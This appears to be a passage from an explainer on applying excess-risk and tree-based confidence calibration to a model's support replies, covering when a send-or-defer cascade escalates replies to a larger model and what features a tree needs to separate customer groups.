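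### From incomes to support replies

The theory covers outcomes with two possible values, so it applies to a support reply that someone marks right or wrong. However, excess risk has a different meaning for replies than for an outcome such as a person's income. Income is the same whichever model predicts it, so a high excess risk means that a better model could predict it more accurately. Whether a reply is right depends on the model that wrote it, so excess risk measures how much a better confidence score would improve the decision to send or defer that reply.

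Suppose the small model gives its overdraft replies a score of 0.10, and 10% of them are right. The desk defers them all, which is the best decision for those replies, so the excess risk is zero. A larger model might still answer 95% of the same questions correctly, but a cascade that escalated only questions with high excess risk would not send it these. For free-text replies, the desk can use the tree to correct the small model's score, but it needs the larger model's results to decide what to escalate.

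The tree also needs features that distinguish the groups. Census records list age, education and occupation, so a tree can separate people by them. For text, Melo and colleagues' method uses the model's internal representation, according to Papernotes. A desk that rents a commercial model would need a separate text encoder or its own labels, such as topic and customer type. If business customers' questions look like everyone else's and the desk doesn't record who sent them, no tree can give their replies a separate score.
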